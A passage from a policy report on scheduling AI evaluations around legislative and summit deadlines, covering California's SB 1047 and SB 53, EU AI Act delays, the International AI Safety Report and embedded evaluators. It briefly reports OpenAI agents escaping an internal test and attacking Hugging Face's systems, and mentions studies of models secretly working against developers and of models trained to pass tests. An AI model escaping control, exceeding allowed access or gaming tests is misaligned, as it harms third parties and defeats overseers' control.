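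Burnham told the committee that waiting for the G20 leaders' summit in November 2027 would be too late. AISI's figures support him on the pace of AI progress, at least for cyber capabilities. AISI had estimated that the length of cyber tasks a model could complete alone doubled every eight months, but by February 2026 the doubling time had fallen below five months. Over the 12 months before the summit, that length would grow almost threefold at the older rate and more than fivefold at the newer one. Yet Burnham hoped to agree the compact, the main proposal for controlling AI, during that G20 presidency. Labour's manifesto had promised binding rules for the most powerful models, and LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025) had already complained that no bill had appeared. None of the measures announced with AISI's letter would put such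 rules in place before the summit.

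## AI laws, summits and reports with fixed dates

Most of the test results in the previous section reached governments that had no decision scheduled. Legislative sessions, summits and statutory reviews have dates that evaluators can look up months ahead. California, the EU and the organisers of the AI summits have all tried to finish technical work before one of these dates. The UK has published many more test results than California or the EU, but has not set a date for an AI law.

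### California's vetoed bill

In 2024 Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, got SB 1047 through the California legislature. The bill would have required developers of the largest models to write safety protocols before training, be able to shut a model down and undergo outside audits. It would also have banned the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). In the terms Casper's group uses, the ban was substantive regulation and most of the rest was process regulation.

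Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In his message to the state senate, Newsom (2024) objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller ones might be as dangerous, and that it ignored how people would use a model. He agreed that California couldn't wait for a catastrophe before acting, but he wanted rules based on an "empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems and didn't explain how much analysis would be enough.

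In a statement published by the California State Senate, Wiener criticized Newsom for calling the risks urgent while urging caution. He also said he would have welcomed the governor's input while there was still time to change the bill. When a governor raises an objection in a veto message, the sponsor has to start again in the next session.

The evidence may not have been Newsom's main concern when he vetoed SB 1047. The San Francisco Public Press' *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* reports that 165 companies and organisations had registered opposition to the bill, and Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* attributes the veto to industry pressure. Newsom still commissioned the analysis he had asked for, and chose three academics to lead it, including Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, who had lobbied against the bill.

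### The experts' report

The working group published a draft of *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* on 18 March 2025 and the final version on 17 June. The report (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) took no position on any bill. It recommended that developers publish their safety practices and test results, that outsiders assess the risks, and that the state collect reports of incidents and protect whistleblowers. Rishi Bommasani had also led the group that argued for basing AI policy on firmer evidence, so the report gives some idea of what that position means for a legislature.

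The final report also shows how quickly evaluation results can enter an official document. In late February 2025 Anthropic warned of a substantial probability that its next model would need stronger safeguards against helping people make weapons. In May it added those safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it couldn't rule out the need for them. Google reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had passed an early-warning threshold for cyberattacks, and a test of virology knowledge found that OpenAI's o3 did better than 94% of expert virologists. All of this appears in the final report, which came out three months after the March draft. According to the report, the evidence on weapons and loss of control had grown even in that time, though many of the newest results came from the developers themselves.

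Bommasani and colleagues warned that "policy windows do not remain open indefinitely", using the internet as their main example. Researchers were writing about weak computer security in the 1970s, when few people used networks. In 1988 a graduate student's program, the Morris worm, spread to 5–10% of all connected machines within a day. Officials prosecuted him but left the internet's underlying design alone, and by the time the internet was a commercial network, changing that design had become very hard. The example supports early action, but they chose it knowing the outcome. A fair test would also include early warnings about problems that never materialized.

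### What reached the law

Wiener introduced a new bill, SB 53, in early 2025. At first it mainly protected whistleblowers (MultiState, *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*, 2025). He said then that he was "closely monitoring" the working group (Lima-Strong, *California Signed A Landmark AI Safety Law. What To Know About SB53*, 2025). The group's draft report came out a week before a Senate committee first voted on the bill. The full Senate passed it 37 to 0 on 28 May (LegiScan, *CA SB53*, 2025), nearly three weeks before the final report.

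The final report therefore came too late for the Senate but in time for the Assembly, which could still amend the bill. Wiener added broad disclosure and reporting rules in early July, and on 16 July the Assembly's privacy committee proposed further amendments based on the report. The early draft probably helped, because it gave Wiener's staff three months to prepare the new text.

| Recommendation | Bill with the committee's July amendments | Bill as amended on 5 September |
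|---|---|---|
| Publish safety practices and the results of tests before release | Yes | Yes, with less detail from developers under $500 million in revenue |
| Incident reports, compulsory for developers and voluntary for the public | Yes, including theft of a model's weights | Yes, but some kinds of incident count only if they cause harm |
| Outside assessment of risks | Yearly audits from 2030 | No audits, but developers disclose whether outsiders took part in their assessments |
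| Broader whistleblower protection | Employees and contractors | Employees only |
| Thresholds that officials can update | The attorney general could revise them | The Department of Technology advises the legislature |

The audit requirement stayed in the bill for about six weeks. The committee had postponed the audits to 2030 so that an auditing industry could grow, but the Assembly's appropriations committee, which deliberates in secret, removed the requirement and released the bill on 29 August. More cuts followed on 5 September. The California Legislature's *Senate Third Reading* (2025) of that date lists 13 changes, including cutting the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million.

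Nobody has publicly explained who wanted each cut. Wiener's spokesman, Erik Mebust, told the San Francisco Public Press that the changes came out of talks with the governor's office, technology companies, advocacy groups and academics. Wiener said on 17 September that he couldn't recall many of the details after the rush at the end of the session. So even a recommendation that arrives on time needs someone to defend it in negotiations during the last two weeks of a session.

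Supporters and opponents of the bill both used the report. The bill's sponsors, quoted in the California Legislature's *Senate Third Reading* (2025) of 2 September, matched the report's recommendations to the bill's clauses one by one. Three business groups correctly cited the report against the bill, because the experts had cautioned against thresholds based on company size and the bill now exempted developers with less than $500 million in revenue from most duties. The exemption also conflicts with Newsom's complaint in 2024 that a law aimed at the largest models would miss dangerous small ones.

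Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto. The Office of the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025) credits the report as the basis of the law. The credit is partly deserved, since the July amendments came soon after the report and follow it closely. But Transformer observes that the experts mostly recommended policies from the bill Newsom had just vetoed, leaving out company liability for catastrophic harm. Wiener already supported those policies, so the report probably mattered more to Newsom, who could sign a milder version of them on the advice of people he had chosen, one of them a former opponent.

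SB 53 was a weaker bill, and Newsom might have signed it even without a report. Anthropic supported it, and OpenAI and Meta commented politely on it after the signing. We can't know whether Newsom would have signed the same text in 2024, because the legislature didn't send it to him that year.

A year later, in September 2026, Newsom signed SB 813, which took up the recommendation on outside assessment by setting up a voluntary system of independent organisations to assess AI models. Its sponsor described it as putting one of the panel's main recommendations into law, according to the Office of Senator Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*. A legislature that meets every year can reconsider a rejected finding fairly soon, though in this case SB 813 dropped the compulsory element.

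### Late code, late standards

The EU passed its AI Act in 2024 and set the dates for its duties before anyone had written the technical documents that explain how to comply. For developers of general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, the first important date was 2 August 2025, when their duties began. A code of practice drafted by independent experts was due by 2 May. The European Commission published it on 10 July, 69 days late and 23 days before the duties began. The code's safety chapter calls for developers of the most capable models to evaluate them and report to the Commission's AI Office.

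The duties started on time anyway. Only a few companies build such models, and most already had staff doing similar work. The Act also let the Commission write its own common rules if the code failed, so nobody could expect to block the duties by delaying the code. The Commission couldn't fine developers until 2 August 2026, which gave them another year to adapt.

Most of the rules for high-risk systems were supposed to take effect on that same day in 2026, and those for AI built into regulated products a year later. High-risk systems are those with sensitive uses, such as choosing job applicants, scoring credit or controlling a medical device, and most of the affected companies don't build frontier models. The Act requires these systems to be accurate, robust and secure, but leaves most of the detail to harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request.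 A company that follows one of these standards is presumed to comply with the law. If there are no standards, each company has to choose its own tests without knowing whether a regulator will accept them.

The Commission had asked for the standards by April 2025, but the standards bodies missed the deadline. Some countries were also slow to set up the authorities that would enforce the rules. On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the high-risk duties in a package called the Digital Omnibus. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, said standards and guidelines had to be in place first and denied that the EU was backing down, according to TRT World's *EU delays rollout of high-risk AI regulations until end of 2027*.

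According to *Digital Omnibus On AI Proposal* (Borg Bugeja, 2026), the new date would have depended on when the Commission confirmed that companies had the standards and guidance they needed. The duties would have begun six months after that for the uses listed in the Act, such as recruitment, and twelve months after for AI built into regulated products, such as lifts. Even without this confirmation, they would have begun by December 2027 for listed uses and August 2028 for products.

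In May 2026, Parliament and the member states reached a provisional deal that dropped the link to the standards and made the two latest dates fixed, as The Brussels Times' *EU pushes back start date for high-risk AI rules in surprise deal* reports. The Omnibus entered into force on 27 July, six days before the listed uses would have come under the old rules. Companies now know when their duties start, but faster work on standards can no longer bring that date forward. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) advises them not to count on another extension, though some may do so because the old date was also fixed and was still postponed.

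### Who gained from the delay

Joerg Heidrich, a technology lawyer quoted in The Decoder's *Europe's answer to AI regulation complexity*, called the postponement inevitable because companies had no practical way to meet the August 2026 date. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, objects that the Omnibus only gave Brussels more time and did not fix the Act's real faults. She thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems.

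Digital-rights groups opposed the package as a concession to industry. On this view, the missing standards gave officials a respectable reason to grant what companies already wanted. American and European technology firms had lobbied the EU to ease the rules, and the US government had also complained about them. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and ASML, asked for a two-year pause. The Commission refused, but four months later it proposed a delay of up to 16 months.

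The sequence fits that suspicion but doesn't prove it. Companies supply many of the experts who write European standards, so they could in principle have slowed the work. But they also benefit from finished standards, which tell them what to build, and committees that work by consensus are slow even when everyone is trying to finish quickly. The sequence does show that people who wanted a delay could use the late standards to argue for one, whatever made them late.

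The Commission's original proposal might have made this problem worse. If duties start only once the technical work is ready, committee members who dislike the duties gain from each month of drafting, at least until the final date. With a fixed date, slow drafting mostly hurts the companies that will have to comply. The code of practice had both a fixed date and a fallback if the drafters failed. The standards also had a formal fallback, because the Act lets the Commission adopt its own specifications under certain conditions, but thousands of companies would have needed those specifications within months.

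### Reviews and alerts under the Act

The AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires the Commission to check every year whether the lists of banned practices and high-risk uses need changing. The Commission must also complete a broader evaluation of several parts of the Act by 2 August 2028 and send a full review to Parliament and the member states by 2 August 2029.

The Omnibus has reduced the evidence that will be available for the 2029 review. Under the old timetable, officials would have had three years of experience with the listed high-risk uses by then. They will now have 20 months, and a year for AI in regulated products. Since officials will need some months to collect and analyse the evidence, much of the review may rest on the first year of compliance, when companies are still working out what the rules mean.

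An evaluator's finding that a general-purpose model has a dangerous capability can reach the Commission before 2029 through the scientific panel of independent experts that the Act created. The panel can send the Commission a qualified alert if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk across the EU. The alert must give the facts and the panel's reasons. The Commission may then demand documents from the developer, test the model itself and, if it finds a serious risk, restrict the model or have it withdrawn from the market.

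This comes close to a trigger, but under the Act the Commission "may" investigate after the experts send an alert, so it can also read the alert and do nothing. Evaluators outside the panel must first persuade its members to send one. Still, the Commission now has legal powers over developers that AISI does not have, and the panel can send it an alert at any time of year.

### Reports written for summits

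Governments at the 2023 Bletchley summit commissioned the International AI Safety Report, which reviews research on what AI can do, what risks it poses and how to manage them. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, chairs it, and AISI hosts part of its secretariat. Each edition has come out shortly before a summit.

| Edition | Published | Summit opened | Days between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interim | 17 May 2024 | Seoul, 21 May 2024 | 4 |
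| First full report | 29 January 2025 | Paris, 10 February 2025 | 12 |
| Second full report | 3 February 2026 | New Delhi, 16 February 2026 | 13 |

These dates come too late for most of the negotiating, but governments see the findings before publication. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) sent a full draft of the 2026 *International AI Safety Report* to a panel of experts nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations. Outsiders can't tell how often those experts talked to their own negotiators, but any who did could have passed on the findings weeks before publication.

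The first full report came out twelve days before the Paris summit and seems to have had little effect on it. The report set out the evidence on cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control, but the summit's statement was mostly about access, jobs and sustainability. The UK and the US refused to sign the statement, and the UK complained that it did too little on national security. An earlier report might not have changed much, because the French hosts had long planned a broader agenda than Bletchley's.

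A summit statement that welcomes the report would be weak evidence that it influenced the negotiations, because diplomats routinely welcome reports. A sentence that changed between drafts after negotiators had read a particular finding would be better evidence, but governments rarely publish their drafts. The report makes no policy recommendations, so a negotiator who wants to use it has to work out what a finding implies for the text. The lack of recommendations probably makes it easier for countries as different as China and the United Kingdom to nominate experts to the same panel.

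The report's influence is clearest in California, although nobody had timed it to help there. Bommasani's group based its summary of AI's capabilities and risks on the first full edition, which came out two months before the group's draft. The Assembly's privacy committee then quoted the passage on the evidence dilemma at the top of its analysis of SB 53. Personal ties probably helped. Bengio reviewed the California draft, and its two lead writers, Bommasani and Scott Singer, later joined the writing group for the 2026 edition. The report was useful in Sacramento because it was already finished when people there needed it, much as climate assessments were when the EPA used them in 2009.

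However, a yearly report has trouble keeping up with AI. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues reported that AI agents could reliably complete coding tasks that take a programmer about half an hour, up from less than ten minutes a year earlier. The team also published shorter updates on capabilities in October 2025 and on safeguards that November. Neither coincided with a summit, which may be an advantage, because officials drafting a rule can use an update whenever it appears.

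### A promise without a date

The King's Speech of July 2024, which set out the new Labour government's legislative plans, repeated the manifesto's promise of binding rules but didn't name a bill. The government still hadn't introduced one by September 2026, and Burnham's November measures didn't include one.

A shortage of evidence probably doesn't explain this. AISI published test results throughout those two years and also briefed ministers privately. California had no testing institute of its own and relied on published research and developers' disclosures about their models, yet it passed a law within a year of the veto.

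The difference is partly in who had to decide, and by when. A California bill that passes both chambers goes to the governor, who has a few weeks to sign or veto it. Newsom felt obliged to explain his veto and then to do something about his own objections. In the UK, the government controls most of the time for debating bills, so a minister who has doubts about a bill can leave it undrafted without losing a vote or publishing an explanation. New test results then have no scheduled decision to inform, just as the US cities' new letters had no regular mailing to go out in.

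Politics may explain the delay to Britain's AI bill better than procedure does. Press reports in 2025 gave several reasons for it, including a wish to align with the Trump administration and a dispute with artists over copyright. A government that badly wanted the bill could have passed it without a fixed date, as governments do with tax rises and emergency laws. British ministers may also worry that American companies would stop sharing models with AISI if a law threatened them. California may have less reason to worry, since most of those companies are based there.

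Ministers asked what the government is doing about dangerous models have pointed to AISI, a respected testing institute, and this may have made a law seem less urgent. If so, a steady supply of evaluations could delay legislation. This is only a hypothesis, and without AISI Britain might have had neither testing nor a law. The British case does rule out the idea that enough good evidence will produce a law on its own. It can't show whether evidence is necessary, because that would require a comparison with a country that legislated without any.

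### What the state reports are for

California and New York have passed laws that will produce evidence by requiring developers to report. Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project, one of SB 53's sponsors, calls this "evidence-generating policy", and it is close to what Casper's group recommends. The reports' effect will depend partly on whether anyone has a decision to make when they arrive.

| Date | What is due | Decision it could inform |
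|---|---|---|
| Within 24 hours | California: incidents that pose an imminent threat | Emergency response |
| Within 72 hours, once the law takes effect on 1 January 2027 | New York: safety incidents, under the RAISE Act | Investigation or enforcement |
| Within 15 days | California: other critical safety incidents | Investigation or enforcement |
| Every three months | California: summaries of risks from models that developers use internally | None named |
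| Yearly, starting in 2027 | California: state summaries of incidents and whistleblower reports | None named |
| Yearly, starting in 2027 | California: advice from the Department of Technology on whom SB 53 should cover | Amending SB 53 |
| By 1 January 2027, if funded | California: plan for a public computing cluster | Whether to pay for it |

The Department of Technology's advice has the clearest purpose because it goes to the legislature, which can change the law. January is good timing, since legislators can usually introduce bills until late February. But the first round arrives as a new governor takes office on 4 January 2027. Newsom commissioned the original report and signed the law, and his successor may not be committed to either.

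The quarterly summaries have the weakest link to a decision. Developers send them to the Office of Emergency Services, the state's disaster agency, which keeps them confidential. They cover the risk from internal use, which is growing because companies now use their most capable models internally for weeks or months before release. Quarterly reporting is frequent enough to keep the findings fairly current, but the agency has no power to stop a company from using a model. Legislators will see only what reaches them through other channels, if anything.

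The July version of SB 53 counted any theft of a model's weights as a reportable incident, but the final version counts theft only if somebody is hurt or killed. Woodside objected that a thief with full control of a model could train away its safeguards, so the state would hear about the theft only after the harm had happened. By contrast, the bill New York's legislators passed in 2025 also covered events that clearly raised the risk of serious harm.

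This distinction mattered in practice in summer 2026, when OpenAI's agents escaped from an internal test and attacked another company's systems. Wiener told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have covered the incident. OpenAI's leaders, who had opposed that bill, have since called for a stronger SB 53. State lawmakers said it was unclear whether AI companies were following the existing law. Officials can't act on a report that a company never files, and California has not yet assigned anyone to audit whether the reports are complete.

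## Methods for scheduling evaluations around decisions

Evaluators can rarely change the date of a budget, a vote or a summit, so they have to schedule their work around it. The simplest way is to count back from the date of the decision.

### Counting back from a decision

The planner first lists the decision points, then works backward from each date, subtracting the time officials need to deliberate and the time needed for clearance, analysis, testing and negotiating access. The result is the latest day the evaluator can ask the developer for a model. The calendar below shows these steps, with illustrative durations, for an invented committee that will settle the text of an AI bill on 1 June 2027.

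| Step | Weeks allowed | Latest start in 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Agree access with the developer | 4 | 2 February |
| Test the model | 4 | 2 March |
| Analyse the results and draft the report | 3 | 30 March |
| Clear the report for release | 2 | 20 April |
| Officials deliberate | 4 | 4 May |
| Committee settles the text | – | 1 June |

An evaluator who asks for access on 2 February will meet the deadline only if nothing runs late. If each of the five steps has an independent 90% chance of finishing on time, the chance that all five do is 0.9⁵, or 59%. Raising that to 90% would require each step to have about a 98% chance, which is high for a negotiation with an AI company.

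Adding spare time to the schedule helps more than trying to perfect each step. If a late step always overruns by two weeks, starting two weeks early leaves room for one late step and raises the chance of finishing in time to 92%. Starting four weeks early raises it to 99%. Keeping the spare time in a single reserve works better than adding a few days to every step, because whichever step runs late can use the whole reserve.

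In practice the steps aren't independent. A developer that is slow to grant access may also be slow to agree on redactions, so delays tend to coincide and use up a small time reserve. AISI's 17-day loss of access in autumn 2026 would have used up a two-week reserve by itself.

People also underestimate how long their own work will take. In a 1994 study by Roger Buehler, Dale Griffin and Michael Ross, students expected to finish their theses in 34 days on average and took 56. Even when asked to assume everything would go badly, they estimated only 49 days on average. Planners should therefore base schedules on records of similar projects instead of guesses.

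AI evaluators now have a few such records. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covers a four-week assessment of AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR published it on 19 May, 64 days after the assessment window closed. The invented calendar allows 35 days for analysis and clearance. Access can also take longer than planned. According to The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026), METR and Redwood Research planned to spend two days at OpenAI investigating the July attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They needed six days over three visits and didn't get a more complete set of transcripts until the last one.

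Chile's budget office has long chosen evaluation methods that it can finish before the budget, but nobody seems to have compared agencies that plan this way with similar ones that don't. Scheduling around a decision fails if the planner has the wrong date, for instance because officials settle the matter informally a month before the formal vote. Delays can also help evaluators. When Trump called off the signing of his AI order on 21 May 2026, anyone with a finished result had 12 more days to use it.

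### An early finding, then the full report

An evaluator who may miss a deadline can release the work in two stages. Before testing starts, they decide what the interim finding will cover and when it will appear. When it is ready, they publish a page or two with the result, how sure they are of it, what they haven't yet tested and when the full report will follow. In the full report, they should state plainly whether the interim finding held up. In the invented calendar, an interim finding halfway through testing would be ready in mid-March, leaving plenty of time to brief the committee.

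In an example from medicine, researchers running RECOVERY, a large British trial of Covid-19 treatments, announced on 16 June 2020 that the steroid dexamethasone had cut deaths among patients on ventilators by about a third. The UK government approved it for these patients the same day. The researchers posted a full manuscript six days later, and a journal published the results in July with nearly the same figures. The early announcement was reliable because the researchers had finished a large randomised comparison and only had to write it up.

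Saving time on the research itself is riskier. In March 2020 the FDA authorised emergency use of hydroxychloroquine against Covid-19 on limited early evidence, and revoked the authorisation 79 days later. Releasing results in stages would not have prevented this mistake, but when researchers promise better evidence by a set date, officials have a reason to choose a response they can reverse.

Rapid reviews offer the best evidence on how working faster affects accuracy. A full systematic review tries to find and assess every relevant study, and often takes more than a year. A rapid review takes weeks or a few months, because the reviewers search fewer databases or leave out certain kinds of study. In *Rapid reviews may produce different results to systematic reviews*, Marshall and colleagues (2019) recalculated 2,512 meta-analyses as if the reviewers had taken such shortcuts. Searching only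 PubMed, a large medical database, changed the estimated effect by 20% or more in about one in ten meta-analyses. The crudest shortcuts changed it by at least 30% in up to a third of them. The researchers found no sign that the shortcuts consistently raised or lowered the estimates.

A shifted estimate doesn't always change the decision. Wagner and colleagues surveyed guideline developers and other users of reviews in 2017, and the typical respondent would accept a 10% risk of a wrong answer in return for speed. By that standard, the mildest shortcut is probably acceptable, but the crudest ones aren't.

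No comparable figures exist for AI tests, but AISI could produce them because it already tests in tiers. It could record its conclusion after the quick automated tests on each model, then count how often full red-teaming overturned those conclusions. It could then report an error rate with every interim finding.

Evaluators can be fairly firm about an early alarming result on capabilities, but should label a reassuring one as provisional. If a model completes a dangerous task in the first week, later testing is unlikely to show that it can't do the task, whereas a failure that week may only mean that the testers didn't try hard enough. This distinction matters because first impressions last, as the Brazilian experiment suggested, and because officials may drop the caveats when they repeat a finding, as Downing Street did in November.

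### Evidence that stays current

An evaluator can keep evidence current for whatever decisions arise, instead of timing an evaluation for one decision. This means choosing repeatable measures, testing new models on a schedule, publishing each round and explaining any change in method. If an evaluator reports every three months and each report takes a month to prepare, the latest published results are never more than four months old. For a capability that doubles every four months, those results would be at most one doubling behind.

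AISI's trends report and the updates to the International AI Safety Report both work roughly like this. Medicine has a stricter version, the living review, which researchers revise whenever important new studies appear. The World Health Organization used this approach for its Covid-19 treatment guideline. In November 2020 it advised against giving the antiviral remdesivir to hospital patients, but in 2022, after more trials, it recommended the drug for some of them. Officials could use the guideline throughout, but they had to notice when the advice changed.

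Living reviews often stop being updated because the work is tedious and funders prefer new projects. *The life and death of living systematic reviews* (Akl et al., 2023) examined 76 of them and found that the typical one had only two versions. None had told its readers that updates had ended. An AI trends report could also stop being updated without notice, and readers might keep relying on its last edition. Printing an expiry date on each edition would be an easy precaution.

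### Evaluators inside the companies

Embedded evaluators, who work inside a developer's offices and use its internal systems, can provide continuous evidence on models the public hasn't seen. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised to host them, as did Sam Altman of OpenAI.

Part of the argument for embedded evaluators is timing. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing the final version of a model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Companies also use models internally, often long before release, and the risk depends partly on how well they monitor that use. An evaluation completed before release can therefore still come after the danger has begun.

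GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) recommends continuous assessments, with detailed public reports at least every three months and a clear way to escalate concerns. Stephen Casper, who argued for process regulation in the debate over the evidence dilemma, co-authored it. The White House accord that AI executives signed in late September included independent evaluation but did not specify how to do it, so developers and evaluators had to negotiate the terms.

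Publication was the hardest point in the talks. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic and OpenAI still wanted strict editorial control on 5 October, partly because they feared that trade secrets would leak. Anthropic said this did not describe all its talks, and OpenAI denied seeking the right to approve whole reports. On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had started work at Anthropic with "employee-like access". OpenAI named its four assessors on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

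| Developer and evaluator | Work and access | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and METR | Six METR staff with company hardware, offices and internal systems, but no customer data or model architecture | Anthropic has no veto, but can require narrow redactions that METR may publicly question |
| Anthropic and SecureBio | Review of the chemical and biological weapons chapter of a risk report | SecureBio needs approval to publish |
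| OpenAI and Apollo Research | Six people for four months, studying whether models secretly work against their developers | Two reports, with redactions of confidential information |
| OpenAI and Transluce | Six weeks from early December, reviewing OpenAI's own alignment tests | Transluce controls the report, but can't publish results on internal-only models |

NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports the Anthropic terms, and Mowshowitz (2026) quotes Apollo's in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. OpenAI has also agreed to let METR study its largest reinforcement learning run. The work of OpenAI's fourth assessor, Goodfire, is closer to consultancy than to an audit, because Goodfire will mainly help OpenAI's own researchers find and fix problems, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* (2026).

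Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI can approve members of some research teams and choose which employees they speak to. Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that their access falls short of what Altman promised. Transluce, one of the evaluators, says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is not comparable to an employee's. It is taking no payment for the work and will publish a list of the requests that OpenAI refused.

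Governments may not get much from these arrangements at first. Transluce's full findings go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and the public version leaves out the unreleased models, which governments would most need to hear about early. The pilot should end in mid-January. If OpenAI reviewed the draft in only a few weeks, California legislators could still use the report before their usual late-February deadline for introducing bills. But nobody designed the pilot around that deadline, and with a longer review the report would miss it.

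Dependence on access can also affect what evaluators write. METR and Redwood stood by their findings on the Hugging Face attack and praised the access OpenAI eventually gave them. They also acknowledged that some of their judgement calls in drafting and redacting the report were influenced by the risk of deterring developers from inviting outsiders after serious incidents. A law guaranteeing access would reduce this pressure, but it wouldn't ensure that anyone acts on the findings. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations may achieve little if their findings have little influence on decisions.

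### Triggers

A trigger lets officials act on a result in any month. They choose a metric and a threshold in advance, specify what must happen when a result crosses the threshold, and set a deadline for the response. They also have to decide who does the measuring, who confirms the result, and how to end the required action later.

The United States has used such a rule to extend unemployment benefits since the 1970s. Under its basic form, people in a state can get up to 13 extra weeks of benefits if at least 5% of the state's insured workers are drawing benefits and that rate is at least 20% higher than in the same weeks of the previous two years. Congress set the thresholds, states calculate the rates, and the Department of Labor publishes the results every week, so nobody has to persuade an official that a recession has begun before benefits are extended.

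The rule failed after the 2008 financial crisis. By late 2010 unemployment had been high for so long that it was no longer much higher than two years earlier, so states were about to lose the extra weeks while many people were still out of work. Congress had to let them compare with a third year. An AI trigger based on marginal risk could fail in the same way. If each new model is only slightly more dangerous than the last, none crosses the threshold, however dangerous the models become.

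Triggers also produce false alarms. Suppose an institute tests one safe model a month, and each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm. The chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 1 − 0.95¹², or 46%. If the institute must confirm each alarm with a second, independent test that has the same false-alarm rate, the chance falls to about 3%. Confirmation takes time, so the rule could require a mild temporary measure after the first alarm, such as pausing a wider release, and reserve more disruptive measures for confirmed alarms.

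Developers set most AI triggers themselves. NBC DFW's *Anthropic announces updates on security safeguards for its AI models* reports that Anthropic updated the thresholds in its safety policy in 2025. One threshold was the ability to help a moderately resourced state programme develop chemical or biological weapons. If tests showed that a model had this ability, the company would add new security protections before releasing it. Such triggers can change what a company does, as when Anthropic added extra safeguards to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025.

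The weakness is that the company sets the threshold, usually runs the tests and can rewrite the policy. Shortly before releasing Opus 4, Anthropic narrowed its security standard so that it no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders. OpenAI said in April 2025 that it might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that Anthropic later dropped its pledge to pause development whenever its safeguards were inadequate. Under the new policy, it would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

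Some revision of thresholds is reasonable, since companies wrote the early ones before anyone knew how to test for them. But a company most wants to change its commitments when they are hard to keep, which is also when they matter most. If the triggers are voluntary, a government has no way to object to the change. California's SB 53 now requires large developers to publish and justify material changes to their safety frameworks within 30 days, which makes quiet revisions harder but doesn't stop them.

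A trigger can also call for new evidence instead of a restriction, which should provoke less resistance. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) describes safety cases, which are documents used in nuclear power and aviation in which a developer argues that a system is safe enough for a particular use. A reviewer checks the argument before the decision-maker sees it. In the paper's sketch for AI, the argument allows for a year of expected gains from better prompting and tools, and for extra training using up to 10% of the original computing power. Once a model exceeds either allowance, the developer must write a new safety case. Officials would then know when an old result was no longer valid. However, critics of safety cases in other industries warn that they can give false assurance because good ones are hard to write and review.

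### Rules that plan their own revision

Lawmakers can also write the next evaluation into the rule. *Planned adaptation in risk regulation* (McCray, Oye and Petersen, 2010) uses the term planned adaptation for programmes that revise their rules as knowledge improves and also work to produce that knowledge. Lawmakers set a review date, list the questions they couldn't answer when they passed the rule, pay for research on those questions, and require the regulator to reconsider the rule once the results are in. McCray and colleagues searched US environmental, health and safety regulation for such programmes and found few.

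The US limit on fine particles is one of the better examples of scheduling research around a decision. When the EPA introduced the limit in 1997, industry challenged two studies linking particles to early deaths. Congress paid for more research and had the National Research Council recommend priorities. The Health Effects Institute, which the EPA and the motor industry fund jointly, organised an independent reanalysis of the original data from both studies. The reanalysis confirmed the main findings in 2000, so the EPA could use it in its next review. That review finished late, as did the other US air quality reviews.

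A review date achieves much less without studies timed to inform it, because there may be little evidence to review. The EU faces this risk in 2029 because it postponed its duties for high-risk AI systems. Lawmakers would need to fund studies when they pass an AI rule and schedule the results for several months before the review begins. This approach, called planned adaptation, fails if the research money disappears or the regulator ignores the review date. It can also fail if a powerful group benefits from the current rule and fights every revision.

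The US Evidence Act of 2018 applies part of this idea to whole agencies. It requires large federal agencies to publish a learning agenda with their strategic plan every four years. The agenda lists the policy questions the agency needs to answer and the data and methods it plans to use. Each year, agencies must also publish a plan of the evaluations they intend to run. The first agendas came out in 2022.

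A learning agenda shows outside evaluators what an agency wants to know, which makes it easier for them to plan backward from a decision. The Commerce Department, for example, could ask how well safeguards tested before a release still work six months later, and schedule the study to end before it prepares a budget request. But learning agendas are part of strategic plans, which follow presidential terms, so after the round due in early 2026 the next isn't due until 2030. The annual evaluation plan therefore suits AI better. The Act also doesn't require anyone to act on the answers, and there is little evidence so far that the agendas have changed decisions.

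### Choosing among the methods

| Method | Speed | Rigour | Legal authority | How someone could manipulate it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backward planning | As fast as the decision requires | Limited by the time available | None | Delay access or move the decision |
| Staged release | Days or weeks for the first finding | Low at first, higher in the full report | None | Release only convenient early findings |
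| Continuous evidence | Recent results always available | Moderate, and better if the measures stay the same | None while developers cooperate | Restrict access, choose the evaluator or redact the report |
| Triggers | Fast once someone confirms the result | Depends on a measure chosen in advance | Needed to bind developers | Set the threshold too high, or train a model to pass the test |
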